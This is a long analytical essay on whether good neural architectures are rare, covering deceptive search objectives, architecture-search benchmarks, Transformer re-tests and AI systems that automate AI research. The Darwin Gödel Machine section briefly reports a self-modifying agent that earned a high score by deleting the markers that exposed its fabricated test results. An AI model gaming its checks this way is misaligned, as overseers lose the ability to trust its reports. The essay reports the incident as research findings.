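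Applied to AGI, the argument is that test scores may rise while research heads into a dead end, like the cul-de-sac in the maze. The experiments show that signs of progress can mislead a search, but not how often they do, because Lehman and Stanley designed the mazes to mislead.

The book's claim that nearly all interesting problems are deceptive also depends on what "deceptive" means. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm won't solve it in a reasonable time, which makes hard problems deceptive by definition. It takes further evidence to show that a hard problem's score leads the search away from a solution, rather than toward one over a very large number of steps.

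A reader of the review objected that finding and using a good heuristic probably works very well in general, and gave the example of A\*, a standard method for finding routes. A\* ranks partial routes by their length so far plus an estimate of the distance remaining. It can use the straight-line distance that failed in the maze because it keeps other routes in reserve and goes back to them when one is blocked. This doesn't refute the maze experiment, where the search was for a network rather than a route, but it shows that a misleading score does much less harm to a searcher who keeps alternatives. Research fields keep some alternatives, because people publish failures and partial successes that others can pick up decades later, though these may not all get funding.

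People have also sometimes aimed at something very ambitious and achieved it. In 1961 the United States set out to land a person on the Moon, and did so in 1969. The steps on the way, such as docking two spacecraft and flying around the Moon, looked more and more like the goal. Stanley and Lehman's best reply is that such projects begin when the strange stepping stones are already in place. The Manhattan Project could aim at an atomic bomb because chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938 while studying what happens when neutrons hit uranium. But this reply doesn't fit Robert Goddard, who had wanted to reach space since he was a teenager and launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926.

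If AGI still needs a discovery like the vacuum tube, working directly on AGI may not produce that discovery, though someone else might make it for other reasons. For example, video game makers paid for much of the early development of the graphics chips that researchers later used to train neural networks. If all such discoveries have already been made, direct work on AGI may be enough, as it was for the Moon landing.

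The stepping-stone argument supports the conclusion that nobody can tell when AGI will come, but not the stronger conclusion that it is far away. If resemblance to the goal is a poor measure of distance from it, so is a lack of resemblance. Someone who looked at the dish in the skull's ancestry would have had no reason to expect a skull 25 generations later. The argument supports even the weaker conclusion only to the extent that AI research is like a maze of this kind.

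### Why large networks get stuck less

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that counts directly against blaming the goal for the failures in Woolley and Stanley's experiment. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull's evolved network into an ordinary layered network with many more possible connections, replaced its parameters with random ones, and trained it to reproduce the skull by gradient descent, the standard step-by-step method. The result was practically identical to the original. Gradient descent failed on the sparse, irregular network that had evolved on Picbreeder. Whether a search for a chosen target succeeds therefore depends on the search method and the architecture as well as on the target.

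Part of the explanation may be that a search is less likely to get stuck when it can move in more directions. Suppose that at a point where the landscape levels off, each independent direction is equally likely to lead up or down. The point is a local optimum if every direction leads down. With 10 directions, the chance of this is 1 in 1,024. With 1,000 directions it is about 1 in 10^301, so there is nearly always a way up. Anna Choromanska and co-authors reported in 2015 that small networks trained on images of handwritten digits sometimes ended with much worse results than others of the same size, while larger networks consistently produced good results.

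The directions in a real network aren't independent, and having many of them doesn't guarantee that one leads to improvement. In the earlier example where each of 100 wrong choices earned a point, none of the hundreds of possible changes to the all-wrong design raised the score. But modern networks have billions of parameters, and experience suggests that bad local optima don't limit them.

This is encouraging only for the search over parameters. A network can score nearly as well as possible on its training task even when that task is the wrong one for producing AGI. Kumar and colleagues also gave their network the correct colour for every point of the skull, and nobody has an equivalent set of correct answers for AGI.

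### Parts that need each other

Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, has a different explanation of why partial results may be poor evidence of progress. He thinks that general intelligence depends on "cognitive synergy" between processes such as memory, perception and reasoning. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) summarises his formal account, in which he defines being "stuck" and treats processes as having synergy if they can help each other when they get stuck. On this view, a system with most of the right parts may still perform poorly, and a narrower system built for the test may easily beat it. Researchers who follow test scores will then pick the narrower system.

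Suppose a task has ten steps, and each process gets stuck on half of all steps, independently of the others. A system with one process completes the whole task about 0.1% of the time. With two processes that can take over from each other, the system completes each step 75% of the time and the whole task about 6% of the time. With four processes, it completes the task 52% of the time, and with eight, 96%. The second process is as good as the later ones, but someone who counted only completed tasks might conclude that it had achieved very little.

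The signal is weak at the start, but counting completed steps would show success rising from 50% to 75% when the second process was added. Partial results would be uninformative only if performance stayed flat under every reasonable measure until the last part was in place. Goertzel's formalism usefully makes the idea of synergy precise, but a definition can't show that intelligence has that much synergy.

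Some evidence goes against the strong version. In 1953 surgeons removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of Henry Molaison's brain. Afterwards he could form almost no new memories of events, but he could still hold a conversation and his scores on intelligence tests stayed normal. One might answer that his other abilities had developed with an intact memory, and that a mind without one from the start would have fared much worse. Language models are a harder case for Goertzel. They have become better at a wide range of tasks through scaling (more computation, more data and larger models), and their designers didn't first have to assemble separate modules for each mental process. A defender of synergy can say that such modules form during training, which would mean researchers don't need to find them themselves, or that the missing ones will turn out to matter.

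### Equal outputs, different insides

Kumar and colleagues found that the network trained by gradient descent draws a skull that looks right but works quite differently from the original Picbreeder network. These networks turn positions into colours, so each neuron's output can be drawn as an image. In the Picbreeder network, these images show left–right symmetry from an early layer onwards, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the images are irregular patchworks, and the two sides match only in the final layer.

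Changing a single connection strength also reveals the difference. In the Picbreeder network, one such change opens the skull's mouth and another makes it wink. In the trained network, such changes distort the image in ways that make no sense. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast in two other images, and it persisted when they used a more common type of neuron. They credit Huizinga, Stanley and Clune (2017), in *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System*, with first making changes of this kind to Picbreeder networks.

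They call the disorganised kind of structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores one idea, such as the shape of an eye socket, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because features that ought to be independent affect each other. They hypothesise that ordinary training tends to produce such structure in large AI systems too, and that this makes them worse at handling unfamiliar cases, being creative and learning new things. If so, a near-success could be a dead end even though every answer it gives is correct. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the hypothesis in causal terms, saying that two networks can give the same outputs on all observed data but make different predictions about what happens when someone intervenes.

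The evidence from language models is weaker. GPT-3, from 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list but failed with a list of words. Kumar and colleagues admit that later models can avoid any particular error, but reply that the fractured structure may still be there. This is possible, but it means that only failures are treated as evidence about the hypothesis. Studies of what happens inside models are better evidence. In one, a model trained on the moves of the board game Othello could keep track of the board, but did so with a large collection of narrow rules instead of the few general ones that people use.

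Kumar and colleagues also discuss why they might be wrong about large models. Their networks learned one image each, and a network that had to draw trillions of skulls might learn one representation of symmetry and use it for all of them. Modern architectures also differ from the simple one they used. Even if large models are fractured inside, a badly organised system would still count as AGI if it could do the tasks cheaply enough, so the hypothesis matters for the search only if the disorder prevents that.

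There is now some evidence that the internal difference has practical effects. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) took pairs of networks with the same outputs and retrained them on part of their input. For example, they changed the slope of one half of a symmetrical curve and then changed it back, many times. The well-organised networks forgot much less about the other half, although they too broke down when a change was too large. These were toy problems, and the well-organised networks came from Picbreeder or were built by hand.

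In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) then used gradient descent itself to produce better-organised networks. They trained a second network to compress the first network's internal activity, and penalised the first whenever that activity was hard to compress. Kumar and colleagues had suggested that regular structure might require an open-ended search like Picbreeder, but this result suggests that a search with a fixed goal can also find it if its score includes the right extra term. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley worked on all three papers, so it would be good for other groups to repeat the experiments.

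In the same paper, Sheppard and colleagues trained a network on division in a number system that wraps around after 96. With an ordinary training method, the network got at least 99% of its training problems right within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on new problems stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps. That accuracy then rose quickly, passing 99% after about 79,000 steps. The compression penalty cut this number by a factor of about 12. At step 20,000 of the ordinary run, an observer could have wrongly concluded from the training score that the network had mastered division, or from the score on new problems that it never would. Regular patterns were forming inside the network well before its accuracy on new problems rose, so its internal structure was a better sign of progress than either score.

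## Experiments on how rare good neural architectures are

Nobody has measured what share of possible designs would reach AGI. Even a large random sample could only set an upper limit on that share. If *N* independently drawn designs all fail, the share is probably below 3/*N*, since a larger share would have produced at least one success about 95% of the time. A design that fails might still have worked with a thousand times as much computation. Researchers have instead measured how often designs do well at easier tasks, such as classifying small photographs or predicting the next word of a text.

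### Neural architecture search

In neural architecture search, a program designs neural networks by trial and error. It picks a candidate from a search space, trains it, scores it on examples it wasn't trained on, and uses the scores to choose a winner or decide what to try next. In most search spaces, the program designs only one small building block, called a cell, and stacks copies of it in a fixed pattern to make the whole network.

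*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) describes a space of cells for predicting text. Each cell has eight nodes. A node takes its input from the cell's own input or from any earlier node, so the first node has one option and the eighth has eight. It then applies one of four operations. The space therefore contains 8! × 4^8 cells, or about 2.6 billion. To sample a cell at random, the program picks an input and an operation for each node, with every option equally likely.

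Scoring the candidates is the slow part. Full training took half a day per cell on a graphics processor (GPU), and the first search methods, which trained every candidate in full, needed thousands of GPU-days. A faster method trains all the candidates briefly, keeps the best quarter, trains those four times as long, and repeats. This took nine minutes per cell on average. With weight sharing, all candidates use a single set of parameters, so a new one needs no training of its own. That cut the time to about 12 seconds per cell, but the scores are less reliable.

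### A table of every design

In *NAS-Bench-101*, Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) trained every design in a small space instead of sampling. The cells had at most seven nodes, nine connections and three kinds of operation. Removing duplicates left about 423,000 designs. They trained each one three times at each of four training lengths, for a total of about 5 million training runs. The task was to recognise photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, so guessing gives an accuracy of 10%.

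The rarity of good designs depends heavily on the accuracy required. More than half of the designs classified over 90% of new photographs correctly, so a blind search would need fewer than two trials on average to find one. The best design reached 94.32%, and a cell modelled on ResNet, a well-known human design, reached 93.12%. Only 11 other designs came within two standard errors of the best one, and Ying and colleagues put the odds of drawing one of these 12 at about 1 in 50,000.

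The table also shows how well the score would guide a search. Designs that were a few changes apart, counting each added or removed connection or swapped operation as one change, tended to have similar scores. This similarity was lost in noise at about six changes. Around 35% of the space lay within six changes of a top design, so a search that makes small improvements would have a fair chance of starting close enough for the score to be useful, though it could still get stuck on the way.

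### Random search as a competitor

If good designs were very rare, a clever search method should easily beat random sampling. Li and Talwalkar compared random search with DARTS, a leading method at the time, which blends all candidate operations and adjusts the blend by gradient descent. On the text task, they measured perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 56 means the predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 56 equally likely words.

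Random search with early stopping tried just over 300 cells, using about as much computation as DARTS, and found one with a perplexity of 56.4, compared with the published 55.7 for DARTS. Random search with weight sharing reached 55.5, but a repeat with different random numbers gave 56.5, so differences of this size may be due to chance. On photographs, DARTS had an average error of 2.76%, compared with 3.03% for random search with early stopping and 2.85% with weight sharing. Earlier comparisons had made random search look worse, partly because they let it try as few as one cell.

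A random sample of 300 designs has about a 95% chance of including at least one from the best 1%, even if the space contains billions. Random search therefore does well when the best 1% are nearly as good as the very best, which seems to be true of these architecture spaces. It would almost certainly fail if only one design in a billion worked.

Even here, searching by early scores sometimes led to the wrong design. Li and Talwalkar trained four designs that DARTS had found for recognising photographs. The one with the lowest error after 100 passes through the training data had the highest after 600.

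### People had already narrowed the space

The main weakness of this evidence is that people had done much of the searching before the program started. Ying and colleagues chose their limits so that the space still contained cells like those of ResNet and Inception, two successful human designs. All three operations were standard components of image networks, and the overall pattern that the cells fitted into was common too. Ying and colleagues also chose the training settings to suit a random sample of designs from the space. *NAS-Bench-201* (2020), a later table of 15,625 designs, used a space inspired by those of the most popular search methods.

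The share of all designs that work equals the share that fall inside such a space times the share of those that work, plus the share that work but fall outside it. The tables measure only the share of designs inside the space that work. If half the designs in a space are good, but the space is a trillionth of everything researchers might have tried, blind search would need about two trillion trials to find a good design there. As with the no-free-lunch theorems, success depends on someone starting with the right bias. When Ying and colleagues presented their table, they said that researchers couldn't separate the benefit of architecture search from that of carefully designing the space and the training procedure.

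A narrow search space can also exclude better architectures. In Li and Talwalkar's comparison on a text task, a hand-designed network with a more elaborate output layer had the lowest perplexity, 54.4. The search programs could change only the cell, so they could not find that improvement.

### Re-testing changes to the Transformer

Published modifications to the Transformer are a more realistic sample of what researchers try. The Transformer is the architecture behind most large language models, and its central operation, attention, lets it combine information from different parts of a text. Each modification looked promising to its inventors, so re-testing them shows how often promising modifications hold up.

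Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, built dozens of Transformer variants in the same software. Most had about as many parameters, or used about as much computation, as a standard 223-million-parameter Transformer. They trained each variant on the same text, usually with the same settings, and then tested it on language understanding, summarisation and question answering. For translation, they trained each variant separately from scratch.

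Of the 51 variants in the results, 15 finished the initial training with a lower loss, or prediction error, than the standard Transformer. Eight of these 15 had noticeably more parameters or needed more computation. Five of the other seven were versions of the gated linear unit, in which one signal controls how much of another passes through. Of the remaining two, one used a simpler way to keep signals within a normal range, and the other was a somewhat deeper, narrower network.

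To check whether they had made mistakes or treated some designs unfairly, Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review their work. The six who replied all confirmed that it was correct. Narang and colleagues also tried 25 more configurations of one variant, the Universal Transformer. Only two improved on its first result, and neither matched the standard Transformer. They suspect that many gains depend on details of the original software. Selective publication could produce the same pattern, because a researcher who tries many changes and publishes the best result will sometimes publish a lucky one.

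This supports only a mild version of the rarity premise. About one in seven changes succeeded (7 of 51), and a laboratory that can test hundreds of changes doesn't need better odds than that. The changes were also small steps from a design that already worked, so we can't infer from them how many unfamiliar designs would work.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 mostly newer modifications and models of 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the standard model three times to see how much its score varied by chance. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that two modifications were better than the standard model and five were worse. The better of the two raised the average score on 12 tests from 48.3% to 49.2%. The other failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts.

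But the strict test may have missed some real improvements. Zhao and colleagues also successfully trained seven promising variants at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the standard model, by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points. They trained the standard model only once at this size, so an unlucky run could have made all seven look better than they were. However, its scores had varied by only about 0.2 points at the smaller size, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

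### Rankings that change with size

Researchers usually try a new design on a small model first, because large ones are expensive. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) tested whether designs that do well at a small size also do well at a larger one. They trained over 100 models of about 15 million to 40 billion parameters, covering ten kinds of architecture, and then fine-tuned and tested them on language tasks.

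One of the ten, the Evolved Transformer, came from an architecture search that started with the ordinary Transformer. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, it led at the two smallest sizes and trailed at the three largest.

| Architecture | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | Extra large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 56.9 | 65.3 | 74.0 | 78.3 | 81.5 |
| Evolved Transformer | 57.1 | 66.2 | 70.5 | 77.1 | 78.3 |
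| Transformer with gated linear units | 57.0 | 67.4 | 74.5 | 74.3 | 82.9 |
| ALBERT | – | 62.0 | 57.2 | 54.1 | – |

The ordinary Transformers in the table range from 16 million to 2.9 billion parameters. The largest Evolved Transformer had only 2.2 billion, which may partly explain why it did worse. But at the "large" size, the Evolved Transformer had more parameters than the ordinary Transformer and still did worse. ALBERT, which reuses the same parameters in every layer, got worse as it grew.

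Some of the reversals are probably noise. The version with gated linear units was four points behind at the "large" size and ahead again at the next size, with no obvious reason for the dip. Trends across several sizes are better evidence. Tay and colleagues found that the ordinary Transformer's loss fell fastest as computation increased, although other architectures sometimes beat it at a particular size. The loss of Performer, which approximates attention with less computation, fell by only 2.7% between the "base" and "large" sizes, compared with 8.4% for the ordinary Transformer.

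Even at a fixed size, loss sometimes predicted test scores poorly. The largest Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text as it passes through the layers, had the same loss as the "large" ordinary Transformer but scored 68.0 on SuperGLUE, compared with the ordinary Transformer's 78.3. In a more extreme case, Zhao and colleagues replaced the usual attention formula with a simpler one, and loss rose by only 2.4% but the average test score fell by 16 percentage points.

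These are real examples of misleading signs of progress, unlike mazes designed to deceive, but they are far less misleading than a score that always leads the search in the wrong direction. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, all seven promising variants that trained at the larger size still beat the standard model, and the two bad ones they re-tested were still bad. The order of the seven changed, but the small-scale tests separated the helpful changes from the harmful ones. However, the comparison only went from 1.2 to 3 billion parameters, whereas Tay and colleagues covered a roughly 180-fold range for the ordinary Transformer.

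A research group can re-test promising designs at larger and larger sizes to catch those that may work only when small. This uses up its limited number of trials, and it still misses designs that look bad when small but might work well when larger.

### Which innovations brought the gains

A statistical study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that better methods reduced the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify which innovations had made training more efficient by removing them individually from a small Transformer and measuring how much more computation it then needed. Most of the innovations had each reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two.

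Combining the tested innovations, including the switch to the Transformer itself, gave a gain of 7.9 over the LSTM, an older architecture that reads a text in order and carries a running memory. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. This gives some support to Clune's point that a component's value depends on the others. But most components helped at least a little when added alone, so a researcher could find them one at a time, much as in the easy version of the worked example.

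The switch from the LSTM to the Transformer was different because its benefit grew with the amount of computation. Suppose that the avoidable part of an old design's loss falls in proportion to *C*^(−0.08), where *C* is computation, and that of a new design falls in proportion to *C*^(−0.1). If they start level at *C* = 1, the new design needs only *C*^0.8 units of computation to match the old design at *C* units, which is less by a factor of *C*^0.2. This factor grows tenfold with each 100,000-fold increase in computation, so a design that is decisive in a large experiment could look like a minor improvement in a small one.

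Gundlach and colleagues found a 7.9-fold saving at a modest level of performance and a 29-fold saving at a higher one. Extrapolating to the computation typical of notable models in 2023, they estimated a 352-fold saving. A better way of dividing computation between model size and training data added a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the 3,360-fold total gain that they could reconstruct. The rule for dividing computation corrected earlier advice that was wrong partly because it came from small models.

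The largest Transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is long. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that the estimate depends on the LSTMs' settings and that better ones might narrow the gap. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had found little sign that gains grow with scale, but it relied on published models that differed in many ways at once. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) regards the evidence for scale-dependent progress as conclusive, which seems too strong for measurements on such small models.

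If the estimate is roughly right, a few large steps mattered much more than the many small ones, at least for efficiency. Such steps may be rare, and researchers may undervalue them in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods might make small models worse and large ones better. Researchers who test new ideas only on small models would miss these methods, and they could not afford to test every unpromising idea at full size.

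### Different designs with similar results

There is also evidence that the choice of architecture matters less than this suggests. In 2024 Roger Waleffe and co-authors compared the Transformer with state-space models, an alternative that compresses the text so far into a summary of fixed size. Both had 8 billion parameters and the same training data. The state-space models did as well or better on many tasks but were worse at copying from their input. A hybrid with a few attention layers beat the Transformer on all 12 standard tests, by 2.65 points on average. In 2025 Shen Nie and co-authors reported that a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over several rounds, was competitive with a Transformer of similar size that wrote from left to right.

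Such results count against the idea that good language modelling requires one precise design. They are weaker evidence about designs in general, because all these systems learn from huge amounts of text by gradient descent, and the diffusion model uses a Transformer internally.

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and co-authors proposed that as different networks improve, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. A representation is the list of numbers a network produces internally for an input. An image network and a language model can be compared using a thousand captioned pictures. For each picture, one lists the ten others that the image network places closest, does the same for its caption with the language model, and counts how many pictures appear in both lists. About 1% would match by chance. Huh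 and co-authors found that better language models matched image networks more closely, but the highest score was only about 16%, and they left open whether that counts as strong agreement.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence across architectures overwhelming, but notes that researchers disagree about what the networks are converging towards. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that the answer depends on how convergence is measured. More capable models agree more on how inputs relate to each other, but this trend is weaker under measures that require closer agreement about distances. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) questions the original measurements. Its objection, as summarised in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), is that larger representations leave more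 room for accidental correlations, so some of the apparent convergence may be spurious.

*Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) compared image networks with activity in the primate visual system. Convolutional networks resembled that activity fairly well even before training because of their inductive bias, while more flexible architectures needed more data to catch up. The differences shrank with enough data, which suggests one reason why architectures might converge. A good architecture may therefore be more a way to save data and computation than a rare requirement for a particular ability.

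Networks do not always converge, however. Kumar and colleagues' two skull networks produced practically the same picture with very different internal structure. Where networks do converge, the cause may be that researchers train them on similar data with similar methods. If this approach can reach AGI, many architectures would then work, which would suggest that good ones are not rare. But they would probably all fail if the approach cannot reach AGI.

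## AI systems that search for better AI

Clune argues that the size of the search space is a reason to automate the search. In what he calls the manual approach to general AI, researchers first discover the building blocks, and then some group works out how to combine them. He thinks combining them may take a very large team years of work, like the Apollo programme, whereas science mostly rewards small teams that publish a few papers a year. His alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, a program that learns to produce general AI by itself. It would search for architectures, learning algorithms, and the tasks and environments in which a system learns. Clune expected the search for environments to be the hardest.

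Clune's main evidence is the history of computer vision. Researchers first tried to program vision by hand. Later they hand-coded detectors for edges and textures and let a learning algorithm combine them. From about 2012 they trained whole networks on images, which worked better. Clune expects the design of learning systems to shift from hand-coding to learning too. But general intelligence has no equivalent of labelled photographs, and Clune accepts that a score for it would almost certainly be flat in many places and deceptive in others. He borrows Stanley and Lehman's example that nobody could breed intelligent life from bacteria by selecting those that did best on IQ tests. He would instead have the program generate an ever wider range of tasks and solutions, in the hope that general AI appears among them.

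The automated systems of 2025 are less ambitious than the algorithm Clune wanted, which would start from scratch. They use language models that have already learnt from human writing and code, and people usually supply the measure used to score the results.

### Propose, test, keep, vary

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for better computer programs. A person gives it instructions, a first program to start from, and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the loop that follows:

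1. Propose: take programs from a database and ask a language model to change them.
2. Test: run the new programs and score them with the evaluator.
3. Keep: add the best of the correct ones to the database.
4. Vary: choose the next programs to change in a way that preserves different kinds of program as well as high scores.

Older evolutionary algorithms such as NEAT make random changes, most of which do harm. A language model was trained on a vast amount of code, so more of its changes are sensible. In the worked example at the start, this would raise the share of trials that succeed as well as the number of trials.

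The best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) calls it the best previously known in this setting. Critics pointed out that older methods do at least as well, including one Shmuel Winograd published in 1968 that also needs 48. But Winograd's method requires that *a* × *b* equal *b* × *a*, which is true of numbers but not of matrices in general. The new method doesn't require this, so one can cut a large matrix into blocks and treat each block as a number. This saves about 2% of the multiplications compared with Strassen's method each time one divides the blocks again, so the discovery is genuine but narrower than the announcement suggests.

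AlphaEvolve also tried 54 matrix sizes. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it matched the best known method for 38 and improved on it for 14. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve was also tested on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, where it rediscovered the best known solution in about 75% of cases and found a better one in 20%. *CodeEvolve* (2025) provides some outside support for the approach, describing a similar open-source system that equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.

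AlphaEvolve has also improved the training of the language models it uses, which could in principle improve its own search. It made one operation in Gemini, Google's language model, 23% faster. This cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so the operation must have taken only about a twentieth of that time. Google DeepMind's follow-up post, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reports that the system found better rules for managing computer memory in two days, a task that had previously taken people months. These are Google's own figures, and neither announcement gives the cost of running the system.

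People still do much of the work of guiding the search. Google DeepMind says it set up most of the mathematical experiments within hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scores that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Counting the multiplications in a program is easy, but when a goal is harder to put into code, somebody has to keep correcting the score.

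### An agent that edits its own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar loop to a coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. Clune was one of the senior authors. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin version tests each change on programming tasks. In each round, a separate model reads the records of a failed task and suggests an improvement, which the agent then makes to its own code. The new agent joins an archive as long as it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

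The system chooses the next parent at random, with a probability proportional to

*w* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*),

where *α* is the share of tasks the agent solves and *n* is the number of working agents it has already produced. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four such offspring gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves only 30% but has none gets about 0.12, so the search is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent. This is a protection against deceptive scores, and it seems to have helped. The best agent's line of descent included two that did worse than their own parents.

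After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs, rose from 20% to 50%. The run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, or $275 per new agent. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version in which the original agent made all the changes and another that kept only the latest agent. Both did worse, though each cost only about $10,000. The improvements carried over to another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 59.5% of tasks with the evolved code and 19% with the original. They carried over less well between sets of tasks. An agent evolved on a different set, Polyglot, solved only 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks.

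The language model stayed the same throughout, so the search covered tools and working methods, not architectures. Some of the gain came from making several attempts at a task and picking the best, which uses more computation. The rules for choosing parents were also fixed, although *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that later systems can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

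The method assumes that an agent which is better at programming tasks will also be better at improving itself. Researchers who built a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, found that this is often not the case. Their system, which the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) groups with the original, scores an agent by how well its descendants perform. Sakana AI, which took part in the original project, also reported a side experiment in which the score was meant to penalise agents for making up test results. One agent got a high score by removing the markers that revealed the made-up results.

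### A search for architectures

ASI-Arch comes closer to a search for new kinds of AI. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used it to look for improvements on DeltaNet, a language model architecture. The computation DeltaNet needs grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas the computation for ordinary attention grows with the square of the length. One language model proposes a design and writes the code, others help to train and test it, and another analyses the result. ASI-Arch can write any code, whereas earlier architecture searches chose from options that people had written.

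The system ran 1,773 experiments on model designs with 20 million parameters, which took about 10,000 GPU hours, and 1,350 of the designs passed the first tests. Xu and colleagues tried about 150 of these at a larger size and counted 105 as better than existing designs. They then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters, which brought the total to about 20,000 GPU hours. The number of successful designs grew almost linearly with the number of experiments, and Xu and colleagues treat this as evidence that more computation reliably leads to more discoveries. But blind search with a constant success rate would also produce linear growth.

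The first version of the paper was titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, after the program that beat the world's best Go players. The gains are small for such a comparison. DeltaNet averaged 51.04% over 14 tests, and the best new design averaged 52.01%. The new design led by 1.5 points on the eight tests that had also guided the search, but by only 0.25 on the other six. The five designs also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42% to 99% more memory. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so DeltaNet used less computing time and might have caught up if given as much.

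The people who built ASI-Arch contributed a lot to its success. When Xu and colleagues gave the same task to OpenEvolve, a general-purpose system like AlphaEvolve, only 8.3% of its attempts produced a usable design, compared with 37.4% for ASI-Arch. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) reports a more recent search that needed far fewer trials. It tested 63 candidates and found one that beat three strong human designs and still beat them at 1.3 billion parameters. The winning design adds a second, simpler memory to one of those human designs.

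### How much AI research AI now does

Most of the figures on AI research inside companies come from the companies themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that existing evidence isn't enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up its own development.

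In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these estimates. In the same month, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained twofold acceleration. The two findings are compatible, because if 26% of the work took no time and the rest went on at its old pace, the whole would be only 1.35 times as fast.

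METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other things, METR criticised the sample size and wording of a survey on how people used the model. It also objected that the report had overlooked how research could speed up substantially well before full automation.

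OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this shows how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot, so the record can't be credited to agents alone. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

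An independent test in July was less encouraging. In *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?*, Kirgis and co-authors gave research questions from two unpublished papers to agents that used Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and Opus 5.5 has since replaced that model. Still, the outcome fits OpenAI's account of agents that carry out research better than they direct it.

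### What ten times as many trials would buy

Suppose one new method in 10,000 leads to AGI, and researchers test 100 methods a year at random. The expected wait is 100 years. If automation lets them test 1,000 a year, the expected wait falls to ten years.

Suppose the methods' benefits appear only in larger models, so that each trial needs four times as much computation. If computation is the limit, a budget that covers 1,000 of the old trials covers only 250 of the new ones, and the expected wait is 40 years. The real factor could be much greater than four. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text. By that rule, each of ASI-Arch's final training runs took nearly 1,000 times as much computation as one of its small initial experiments, so all 1,773 of those experiments together used about as much as two final runs.

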